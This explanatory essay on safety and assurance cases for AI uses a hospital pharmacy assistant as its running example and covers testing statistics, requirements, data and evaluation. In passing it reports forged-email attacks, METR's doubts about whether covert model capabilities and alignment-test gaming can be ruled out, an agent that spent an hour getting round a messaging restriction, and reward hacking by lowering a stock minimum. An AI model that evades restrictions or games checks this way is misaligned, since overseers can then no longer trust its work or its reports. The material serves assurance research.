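An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts people can rely on, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

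A small case for the pharmacy assistant might begin with the claim that its ordering on adult wards will not leave a patient without a critical medicine or with the wrong dose of one. Three narrower claims could support that claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| With honest emails and correct records, the assistant orders the right medicine in the right strength | 3,000 test orders without a dangerous error | Did the tests include enough orders for morphine and insulin? |
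| A forged email cannot change the hospital's orders without a pharmacist noticing | Attack tests, and a rule in the ordering software that rejects unfamiliar addresses | Could an adversary cancel an order instead of redirecting it? |
| If the assistant stops, pharmacists can order urgent medicines by hand within four hours | A timed exercise with the present staff | Would this work at night, or if the wholesaler's system failed too? |

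Only the claim about honest emails concerns what most people would call the assistant's own safety. The others concern security and the fallback, but the safety claim fails if either is false. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a British government security agency's slogan, "if it's not secure it's not safe", which covers the dependence on security but not on the fallback.

The case also has a gap, because its supporting claims assume correct stock records, and a technician can mistype a number without any attack or outage. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, the supporting claims must together guarantee the main one, so the vendor would have to add a claim about the records or narrow the main claim. The method also uses "defeaters", which are doubts that anyone can attach to any part of the case. The vendor must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and must keep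 the refuted ones on file so that later reviewers can see the answers.

If the hospital is 95 per cent sure of each of the three claims, and they are independent, it can be about 86 per cent sure (0.95³) that all three hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, it must be about 98.3 per cent sure of each. The claims may not be independent, because a network failure could disable both the email checks and the telephones. Confidence in all three is 95 per cent if they can only fail together, and 85 per cent if no two can fail together, because the three 5 per cent doubts then add up to 15. Independence therefore matters little with three claims, but with ten the range is 50 to 95 per cent.

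The rule about the weakest characteristic looks slightly optimistic, because confidence in a conclusion that needs every claim to be true can't exceed confidence in the weakest claim and is usually lower. For example, confidences of 95, 95 and 30 per cent in three independent claims give only about 27 per cent confidence in the conclusion.

The value of a piece of evidence depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that the assistant resists forged emails well or badly, and the vendor then reports that a week of attack tests found nothing. A good assistant would pass these tests 95 per cent of the time. If the testers knew only a few tricks, a bad one might pass 60 per cent of the time, so the hospital's confidence that the assistant is good should rise only from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). If the testers were skilled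 enough to miss a bad assistant only 5 per cent of the time, the same report should raise that confidence to 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask what else could have produced each piece of evidence, including whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well.

### What failure-free tests can show

Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurance case should judge separately how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, the vendor of an assistant might claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 safe orders in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. That many safe orders in a row would therefore support the vendor's claim at 95 per cent confidence.

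The general limit after n trials without a failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, reports that a system's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure, and as high as 5.8 per cent after 50. An afternoon's demonstration in the pharmacy can therefore rule out only a product that fails often.

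Failures make the test longer. If one order in the run is dangerous, the vendor needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a way to plan for this. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the approximate number of randomly chosen tests is

n = z²p / d²

Here p is the expected failure rate, d is the margin of error the tester will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the assistant fails once in 2,000 orders and the vendor wants to show the rate is below 1 in 1,000, both p and d are 0.0005. The test needs about 7,700 orders, of which about four will fail. With so few failures, the formula is only a rough guide.

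These numbers hold only if the tests resemble actual use. The same paper proposes assigning probabilities to the conditions of use and drawing test cases at random according to them, and notes that a developer's existing test cases often follow a different pattern. The vendor's 3,000 past orders may be mostly for dressings and paracetamol. A hospital that orders morphine twice a week would need almost 29 years to collect 3,000 morphine orders. Simulated orders are quicker to produce, but the vendor must show that the simulation is realistic. If the model provider replaces the model, the old test run gives little evidence about the new one.

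The arithmetic also assumes that nobody is attacking. A test with 3,000 honest emails has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the one-in-a-million combination of characters that makes an assistant drop an order, so passing the test is almost no evidence that the assistant can withstand an attacker who knows the combination.

### Criticism from engineers of critical systems

Some safety claims are too strong to establish by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a target for aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that target by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. Aircraft makers instead rely on detailed knowledge of how each part works, and on slow, expensive checks that the software meets its specification.

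Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. As evidence of the first problem, they report that no accident to a modern aircraft happened because the checks on its software failed. The causes lay earlier, in requirements that overlooked or mishandled a danger. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the effects of a fault in a single sensor.

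A developer of general-purpose models can't easily avoid such mistakes because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to order morphine or to write birthday cards. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately from its role in a particular aircraft. By the same reasoning, a model provider's assurance that its model is safe cannot replace the hospital's own safety case, because the dangers depend on how the pharmacy uses the model.

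Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, deliver "very low confidence" because nobody has a theory that justifies inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. They found that the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on such tests and on adjusting the model afterwards, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

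They recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does and that engineers can examine thoroughly. The pharmacy's cap of a week's supply is a guard. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. The ordering software can easily check a quantity, but it can't tell whether the ward needs the medicine. A second model could check that, but the vendor couldn't assume that the two models would make different mistakes.

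Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer an argument from design to one from probability where both are possible. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and this is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, if the assistant has no permission to cancel orders, the hospital only needs to check that the permission is absent, and doesn't need to estimate how often a forged email would make the assistant cancel the insulin.

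Bloomfield and Rushby made this criticism in late 2024, and part of it is now out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes isolated environments for the company's models and classifiers that block some of their actions, so at least one leading developer now documents barriers outside the model. But a classifier trained on examples is still hard to examine thoroughly and does not give the strong assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby want from a guard. Their complaint about the missing theory also still applies.

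### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues try to adapt safety cases to AI instead of replacing them. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers design a system to a specification, know how it can fail, and can freeze the design after approval. But developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, and another company may update the model without notice.

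The paper catalogues the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, and combines them into reusable patterns for common problems. For instance, when there is no agreed right answer, a developer can argue that a new system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker because often nobody certified the old system either.

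The comparison also has to account for how dangerous the errors are. Suppose pharmacists get one order in 500 wrong and the assistant gets one in 1,000 wrong. If one in 20 of the pharmacists' errors is dangerous, they make one dangerous error per 10,000 orders. If one in five of the assistant's errors is dangerous, it makes one per 5,000 orders, which is twice the pharmacists' rate even though it makes half as many errors overall.

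To handle models that change, Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims to live measurements and updating the case whenever new results come in. If the provider replaced the assistant's model, the vendor would have to recheck the claims about correct orders and forged emails, but not the claim that staff can order by telephone, which doesn't depend on the model. This is the most useful part of the proposal for a company that rents its model, though it works only if the company learns that the model has changed.

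The paper applies the approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Such an example can show that the templates help people organise a case, but not that they make systems safer. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in assurance. A ready-made template could encourage both if a vendor fills it in without looking for reasons its claim might be false.

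### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a prominent example of a safety argument structured this way. One section argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The first claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to catch misbehaviour. This claim is important because a clean record is weak evidence if the models could have hidden what they did. One limitation Anthropic lists is that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

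Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

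A hospital can consistently accept the conclusion that a system is safe and reject the evidence offered for it. If the pharmacy assistant can only draft orders for a pharmacist to approve, the hospital could reasonably call the risk low even if the vendor's tests were poor. If the vendor then lets the assistant submit orders by itself, the hospital can no longer rely on the pharmacist's approval and needs the test evidence that was never collected. Similarly, a safety argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities stops holding as models improve.

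Another part of Anthropic's previous report argued that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) had similarly found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but the sample was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

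In a separate review of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record, like a long run of failure-free trials, is good evidence against frequent, visible harm, but weaker evidence about rare failures or a more capable successor.

The argument from limited capabilities may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

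Outsiders can check only part of this. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. It did remove material from a study METR published in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

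Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a less careful developer. But without settled methods, readers can't rely on a reviewer's approval as they would on a routine audit, so they need to see more of the evidence. METR's descriptions of the gaps at least show readers which conclusions they are taking on trust.

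## Deciding whether AI fits, setting requirements and preparing data

An assurance case starts from a claim about a system in a particular setting, so a company has to decide what it wants an AI product to do and where it will use it before anyone can gather evidence. Many practitioners find this early work hard, and BSI heard about some of their difficulties while studying safe, secure and resilient AI for the AI Standards Hub.

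### What BSI heard from industry

The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, opened in October 2022 to help people in the UK use and shape AI standards. BSI then interviewed people in industry and held workshops. The Hub's *Towards safe, secure and resilient AI* (2023) announced one workshop, a two-hour online session on 26 January 2023 for customers and suppliers, including organisations that had not yet deployed AI. According to BSI's *Generative AI and Standards* (2023), small firms, large firms and academics took part in the research.

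Jackson's *Exploring safe, secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI*, the main account of the findings, reports that participants found safety the hardest of the three terms to define. They thought it could mean the safety of deploying a system or of the outcomes when people use it, and that each carried its own risks. They understood security better because cybersecurity standards already existed, and they thought these should apply to AI as to any other digital product. But they also saw new ways to fool AI, such as putting stickers on stop signs to mislead a self-driving car or wearing make-up to avoid facial recognition.

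Resilience was more complicated. Participants emphasised robustness, repeatability and consistent outputs, while Jackson adds that organisations and people, as well as computers, need to be resilient. Repeatability is closer to what engineers call reliability, and it is not enough for resilience because an assistant could order the wrong tablets every week.

Participants found it hard to judge whether an organisation should use AI for a task at all, and whether it had enough data to build an accurate model. A system must also suit its context. For example, voice recognition may need training on many languages, accents and dialects, and buyers need to know what to ask for. Participants also had trouble setting and measuring performance expectations, ensuring the quality of training and test data, dealing with bias, and arranging adequate logging and monitoring.

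Jackson does not say how many people BSI interviewed, how it chose them, what it asked or how many of them held each view. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) mentions consultations with over 100 stakeholders for the Hub's work on trustworthy AI, but not how many of them BSI interviewed. The findings are therefore a useful list of difficulties, but they do not show how common each one is. Later studies with published methods examine several of these difficulties more closely.

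### Whether to use AI at all

Few companies seem to have a formal way to decide against AI. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 28 practitioners about projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have abandoned. Most reported no set process for this decision. One practitioner warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

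The survey produced 17 such cases, of which 12 were abandoned and five went ahead. Difficulties in development, such as missing data or poor performance, played a part in 14 of them, a lack of resources in nine and ethical concerns in only three. Chappidi and Singh also examined 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, where ethical concerns played a part in 81. The two results are compatible because the database mostly records systems that caused public controversy after release, whereas a project abandoned for lack of data rarely makes the news. Neither sample can show how often companies abandon AI projects, but the survey suggests that practical problems stop many projects before ethical concerns come up.

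Some of these problems were visible early. One team that wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse had no full record of the true answers and stopped at the planning stage. Two other teams also struggled to obtain true answers, but continued until they were training or evaluating a model.

The pharmacy can ask the same questions about each part of the assistant's job. A fixed rule, such as ordering 100 boxes when fewer than 40 remain, handles paracetamol well and is easy to check. Supplier emails are harder for fixed rules because they vary widely in form, so a language model has an advantage there. The hospital might therefore buy a product that uses a language model to read emails but calculates most orders without one.

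### How a postcode carries the past into a decision

BSI's interviews also included an example where AI worked as designed but may have been the wrong choice. A US insurance provider's model had learned from its training data that certain zip codes were associated with certain levels of risk. As a result, people in some areas received poorer credit scores and were refused loans. Jackson doesn't explain how an insurer's model came to affect loans. The stated purpose was "actuarial fairness", meaning treating each customer according to the expected cost of serving them.

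A proxy is a piece of information that stands in for another. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two areas. In the northern area, 7,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 1,000 in the southern area. For decades, banks offered people in the north only expensive loans, which left many families without savings. The lender's records now show that 8 per cent of northern borrowers fail to repay, against 4 per cent in the south.

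The lender removes ethnicity from the data and trains a model to predict who will repay. Postcode helps predict repayment, so the model gives every northern applicant an 8 per cent risk of default. The lender refuses anyone above 6 per cent. It therefore turns down 7,000 of the 8,000 minority applicants (87.5 per cent) and 3,000 of the 12,000 others (25 per cent), even though the model does not use ethnicity.

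The prediction is correct on average, but 9,200 of the 10,000 people refused would have repaid. Suppose half of them have savings and a 4 per cent risk, the same as the average southern borrower, and the other half have a 12 per cent risk. A lender that asked about savings could accept the first half. Refusing all of them makes it harder for northern families to build a good record, and because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, it can't use its next set of training data to correct the mistake. Deleting the postcode may not help, since another input, such as the branch where someone applied, can reveal the same area.

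*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes two ways to look for a proxy. A tester can fit an equation of this form to past decisions:

outcome = a + b × (ordinary risk factors) + c × (postcode) + d × (ethnic group)

The tester fits it with and without the last term. If c shrinks when the ethnic group is included, the postcode was partly acting as a proxy for ethnicity. In the other test, the tester tries to predict ethnicity from the model's inputs. In the invented example, guessing from the area alone is right for 80 per cent of applicants, while always guessing the majority group is right for 60 per cent. This shows that the postcode could act as a proxy, but not how much it affects the lender's decisions.

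Both tests require data on ethnicity, which companies may not have. British motor insurers told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that they do not collect it. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues therefore matched 6.1 million policies to census data for small areas. In Luton, where 43 per cent of people belong to ethnic minorities, the difference in premiums was almost £300 before adjustment. Adjusting for expected claims, age, type of area and policy details reduced it to £28 on a premium of £627.

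This is good evidence that postcodes can help predict risk. However, the expected claims came from the insurers' own models, so adjusting for them could hide any bias already in those models. Barakov and colleagues reduced this worry by showing that actual claims were also generally higher in areas with more minority residents. They describe their analysis as descriptive, not causal. It can't show why claims are higher there, or whether insurers should charge a careful driver in Luton more because of her neighbours' accidents.

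### Safety or fairness?

BSI's interviewees counted the refused loans as a safety problem because they used "safety" in its wider sense, which includes any harm from using a system. Many people would call the refusals a fairness problem, and NIST lists fairness separately from safety. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a refusal is a safety failure only if it endangers someone's life, health or property, or the environment.

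The wider sense of "safety" has a practical advantage. Nothing in the lender's software broke and nobody attacked it, so a reviewer who looked only for faults and intruders would approve it. But safety engineers usually try to make failures rarer, which does not fit this case well, because the lender could make its estimate of 8 per cent more precise and still refuse the same people. Someone has to decide how much of the burden of past discrimination a customer should bear, and that is a question about fairness. Listing safety and fairness as separate requirements is clearer, because neither then depends on how a reviewer defines "safety".

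### Why requirements are hard to write for a trained model

A requirement states what a system must do, or must not do, in a form people can check. For the fixed rule about paracetamol, a tester can set the stock to 39, 40 and 41 boxes and see whether the program orders correctly. A trained model has no such boundary in its code. The choice of training data partly determines what it will do, whether or not anyone wrote that down as a requirement. A developer who trains a voice system without any speakers from Glasgow has in effect chosen to serve them less well.

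The conditions of use are also open-ended. "Recognise all accents" cannot be tested as written, because nobody has a complete list of accents and the wording does not specify how many words the system may get wrong or how noisy the room may be. A testable version might require the system to transcribe at least 95 per cent of words correctly for each of twelve named accents, with 50 speakers of each, recorded in a working call centre. The target applies to each accent separately because a system that gets 98 per cent of words right for nine-tenths of speakers and 68 per cent right for the rest still averages 95 per cent.

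The rewritten requirement is narrower than the original. It covers only twelve accents, so the buyer must also specify what happens when a caller has a different one, such as transferring the call to a person.

Setting requirements is harder for agents because they take actions. *4D-ARE* (2026), a paper on requirements for language-model agents, points out that older methods assume consistent behaviour, whereas these agents are probabilistic. It argues that rules about what an agent must not do should be primary constraints instead of exceptions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that, of five stages of development, requirements had received the least attention and testing the most. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) argues that as AI makes code cheaper to write,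 engineers' work shifts towards expressing and checking requirements.

Two of the methods that Ge and colleagues describe suit the pharmacy well. In the first, developers identify what people value, how they could lose it, and what unsafe behaviour would cause the loss, then write a requirement prohibiting that behaviour. In the second, they list the information and authority an agent needs before it takes an action, and require the agent to ask someone if either is missing.

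### Requirements that go out of date

A good requirement can become wrong when the product changes. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) studies this problem in the car industry, where perception systems use cameras and other sensors to detect what is around a vehicle. Requirements debt is a build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. It lets a team move faster now but takes more work to fix later.

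Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each, then sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes. Most of the participants worked in or around the Swedish car industry, for manufacturers, suppliers and data-labelling companies. The paper reports 13 companies, but its participant list names only 11, because Volvo and Zenseact each appear twice.

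One form of debt is semantic drift, in which the written requirements no longer match what the system does. A perception system that once only detected pedestrians may now also predict where they will walk. If nobody has written down how accurate the predictions must be, testers have no standard for passing or failing them. The pharmacy could have the same problem if a new model starts suggesting substitutes for medicines that are out of stock. The old requirements cover only summarising emails and placing orders, so the system could pass every test without anyone checking the substitutes.

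Another is a validation backlog, which grows when a team changes the software faster than it can test it. If the pharmacy assistant's vendor releases a change every 10 days and a full retest takes 20 days, then after 200 days it will have released 20 changes but completed only 10 retests. Saeeda and Abraham also describe safety assurance lag, in which hazard analysis and safety evidence fall behind the product. New sensors can cause similar trouble, since a change in one sensor's range may affect requirements throughout the system. Regional rules can too, and an engineering manager said that safety tests once followed a single European programme but that "each and every country" was now adjusting them.

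Saeeda and Abraham conclude that the debt arises mainly because data and models change faster than the process for updating requirements, not simply because people are careless. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure the debt or show that it caused any accident or delay. Some of its evidence is also thin. The section on computing advances that make old test results obsolete quotes only one participant, who predicted a move "from binaries into quantum in the future".

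The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on these weaker points. It recommends safety cases that the team updates whenever it retrains a model, and a debt register that lists the tests and compliance checks the team still has to do. The register won't shorten a 20-day test, but a manager can use it to see which 10 changes nobody has fully tested.

### Preparing data that people can trace

Past orders used to train the pharmacy assistant record what the hospital obtained, not what its patients needed. Suppose the hospital normally needs 50 boxes of an antibiotic a week, but a shortage cut deliveries to 20 boxes for 10 weeks of a 50-week record. The average is 44 boxes, so a model trained on this record may order 12 per cent too little. Past orders are a proxy for need, as the postcode was for the ability to repay. The vendor can correct the record if somebody has marked the shortage weeks.

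Practitioners often lack this kind of information about their data. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union between April and December 2025. Ten had technical jobs, mostly in banking, transport and other large businesses, and four worked on legal compliance in auditing. The interviews covered the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act, which requires suitable and representative data for high-risk systems. Participants described their own work and also discussed invented situations, which made it easier to talk about failings without accusing their employers.

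Companies often had difficulty tracing data from its source to the finished model. One data scientist said it would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". The teams that collected data often didn't know which details mattered to the people building the model, who didn't know what anyone had checked. Existing tools could record that a data set had changed, but not why, or whether the company was still allowed to use it for a new purpose.

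Deleting data was harder still. If a patient asks a company to erase her record, an engineer can remove it from the main database, but traces may remain in older copies, figures calculated from it and models trained on it. One participant said retraining "becomes expensive or infeasible".

Responsibility was unclear too. "We thought legal was supposed to review these procedures," one participant said. "Legal thought we were controlling it." Lawyers and engineers can also mean different things by accurate data. Lawyers ask whether each person's record is correct, while engineers look at statistical patterns across the whole data set. Swapping two patients' weights leaves the average unchanged, but either patient could get the wrong dose.

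Commercial pressure can also delay repairs to a model that does worse for some groups. One engineer said the team wanted to fix such gaps but the business wanted the model live, so it became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Several participants said attempts to make a model fairer rarely had clear acceptance criteria, the conditions a change must meet before a team adopts it. Suppose the pharmacy assistant handles 150 adult orders and 50 children's orders a week, and gets one in 1,000 adult orders and one in 50 children's orders wrong. Retraining would double the adult error rate to one in 500 but cut the children's rate to one in 200. The expected number of wrong orders would fall from 1.15 a week to 0.55, but adult patients would be slightly worse off. If the hospital has agreed in advance that no ward may exceed one error in 200, the vendor knows it should adopt the change.

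Wang and Groth recruited participants through professional contacts and events, and relied on what they said without seeing their systems. People who agree to discuss compliance may care about it more than most. The study therefore can't show how common these problems are, but it found them even in large, regulated companies, where one would expect the best records.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

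Suppose the hospital's first draft reads: "The assistant must order medicines safely, resist cyberattacks and be resilient." Nobody could object to these goals, but they are too vague for the hospital to show that a vendor has failed to meet them.

The hospital should first define the conditions of use. It might limit the assistant to adult wards, 600 approved medicines and eight named wholesalers, and require it to pass anything else to a pharmacist. It can then set requirements by starting from each harm and working out how to prevent it. To prevent the mix-up between two strengths of morphine, for example, the assistant must stop and ask whenever more than one strength matches.

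| Property | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety | Fewer than 1 order in 1,000 is for the wrong medicine or strength, shown with 95 per cent confidence. A pharmacist approves every order for morphine, insulin and 20 other high-risk medicines. |
| Security | An adversary who can send any email, but has no login, cannot change a delivery address, cancel an order or make the assistant order more than a week's supply. The ordering software enforces these limits. |
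| Resilience | If the assistant stops at any hour, staff can order all urgent medicines by hand within four hours, without using the same model provider. When it restarts, it repeats none of their orders. |
| Data quality | The test data include at least 300 orders for each high-risk medicine, with the source and date of each, and mark every period of shortage. |

Putting numbers on a requirement lets people see how much risk they are accepting. At 200 orders a week, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about ten wrong orders a year. If staff catch 19 in 20 of them at delivery, about one reaches the shelf every two years. The hospital might accept that for skin cream but not for morphine, so the high-risk medicines also need a pharmacist's approval. If these medicines make up 30 of the 200 weekly orders, a pharmacist would have about six to approve each working day, few enough to read each one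 properly.

Some requirements contain numbers but still can't be checked. The hospital might want an alert within an hour whenever more than 2 per cent of orders have the wrong quantity. But the assistant places only about five orders an hour, so a single mistake makes the rate 20 per cent, and an hour without mistakes is little evidence that the rate is below 2 per cent. A better requirement would be for the ordering software to hold any order that is more than double, or less than half, the past month's average for that medicine.

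Each requirement also needs someone responsible for it and a list of events that trigger a review. The chief pharmacist could be responsible for the list of high-risk medicines and review it whenever a ward opens or the provider changes the model. The vendor can't write that list alone, because it doesn't know which medicines this hospital's patients can't go without for a night.

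## Testing AI products before release and monitoring them afterwards

Once the hospital has requirements it can check, the vendor can test the pharmacy assistant against them. Ordinary software tests rely on the same input always giving the same output, and on someone knowing what that output should be. Both conditions hold for a fixed reordering rule, but not for a language model that summarises supplier emails, because it may word a summary differently each time and many wordings would be acceptable.

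Microsoft's product teams met this problem early. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) conducted 26 interviews there and collected 332 survey responses, 182 of them about work with language models. One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?", which had started many arguments. About 77 per cent of respondents said testing took a lot of manual effort. The percentages are rough, because the study covers one company and fewer than 3 per cent of the people emailed replied, but later studies found much the same difficulties elsewhere.

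### Choosing test cases

Many teams put agents into use without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial, between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results.

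Building a benchmark takes a lot of work. Regulated fields often lack public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Products also differ from client to client, so a test set that suits one hospital may not suit another. Teams in several fields had settled on a less laborious method. They start with a small set of questions and approved answers, collect real interactions, and ask experts to add new cases.

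The pharmacy assistant's vendor could begin with 500 randomly chosen past emails and have a pharmacist record how the assistant should handle each one. Most would be routine delivery notices, so the vendor should add rare and dangerous cases, such as a shortage notice at the bottom of a long advertisement. It should report scores for the two groups separately. A combined score would not show how well the assistant performs in everyday use, because the dangerous cases would be far more common in the test than in the inbox.

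Test sets also become less informative with reuse. If the vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions after every failure on the same 500 emails, the assistant will eventually pass nearly all of them, perhaps without getting better at any others. The vendor therefore needs a second set that its developers never see. Public benchmarks have the same weakness. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that developers optimised for these benchmarks so heavily that the benchmarks stopped being a useful reference within about three months.

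### Deciding what counts as correct

Suppose an AI product summarises a wholesaler's email saying that the 5 mg tablets are out of stock until March. A test that accepts only one exact sentence would fail many good summaries. About 43 per cent of the Microsoft respondents had tried accepting a range of outputs instead, for example by measuring how similar an output is to an approved answer. But "in stock until March" differs from "out of stock until March" by only two words, so a similarity score could pass a summary that reverses the meaning. It is safer to have an ordinary program check the medicine, strength, date and availability, which each have one right answer, and to use judgement only for clarity and completeness.

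Many teams give part of that judgement to a second language model, which scores the first one's outputs. About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried such a judge, but about two-thirds reported that evaluations using language models were unreliable. A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the vendor knows how often it makes them. Let r be the share of outputs the judge rejects, s the share of bad outputs it rejects, and f the share of good outputs it wrongly rejects. The true share of bad outputs is then

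p = (r − f) / (s − f)

If an AI judge rejects 90 per cent of bad summaries and 5 per cent of good ones, and it rejects 6.7 per cent overall, the true failure rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. People have to label a sample of outputs to estimate the 90 and 5 per cent figures, and they must do it again whenever the judge's model changes.

Human review remains the main check on AI agents. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74 per cent used human reviewers and 52 per cent used a model as judge. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also had people check its judgements. Some teams sent experts the outputs on which the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest, because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

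Even experts sometimes have to wait to learn whether an agent's output was correct. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, learns of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money.

Software is one of the easier fields in which to test AI agents, because a program can run the code they write, but practitioners still struggle. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 others. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees described having no reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Existing tests could be out of date and reject a better solution, and code that passed them could still be insecure or hard to maintain. This was one of six challenges the researchers identified. The percentages in the table are the shares of survey respondents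 who rated each practice effective.

| Challenge | Example from the interviews | A suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable evaluation signals | The same agent gets different scores in two runs | Decide how to check a task before assigning it (75%) |
| Instability after model updates | A system gets worse although the team has changed nothing | Separate lasting parts of the software from workarounds for the current model's weaknesses (68%) |
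| Performance put before safety | An agent spent nearly an hour getting round a restriction on sending messages | Enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt (81%) |
| Unwritten knowledge | Only the original developer knows why the code works as it does | Have the agent stop and ask a person (84%) |
| Code that outpaces understanding | A week's changes grew from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or more | Let AI maintain the code, checked by tests (54%) |
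| Poor measures of productivity | One organisation expected 15 million lines of AI-written code a month but couldn't say what they were worth | Treat the volume of code as a warning sign, not a target (66%) |

Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and most of the survey respondents came from a site that recruits study participants. The list is good evidence of what can go wrong, but a hospital supplier with six engineers may rank its priorities differently.

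An agent can also pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. If the vendor tests whether any medicine is below its minimum stock level, the assistant could pass by lowering the minimum. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at spotting such cheats. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The vendor could give the assistant the ability to edit the minimum in a test system, tell it not to, and record whether it does.

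### Repeating the trials

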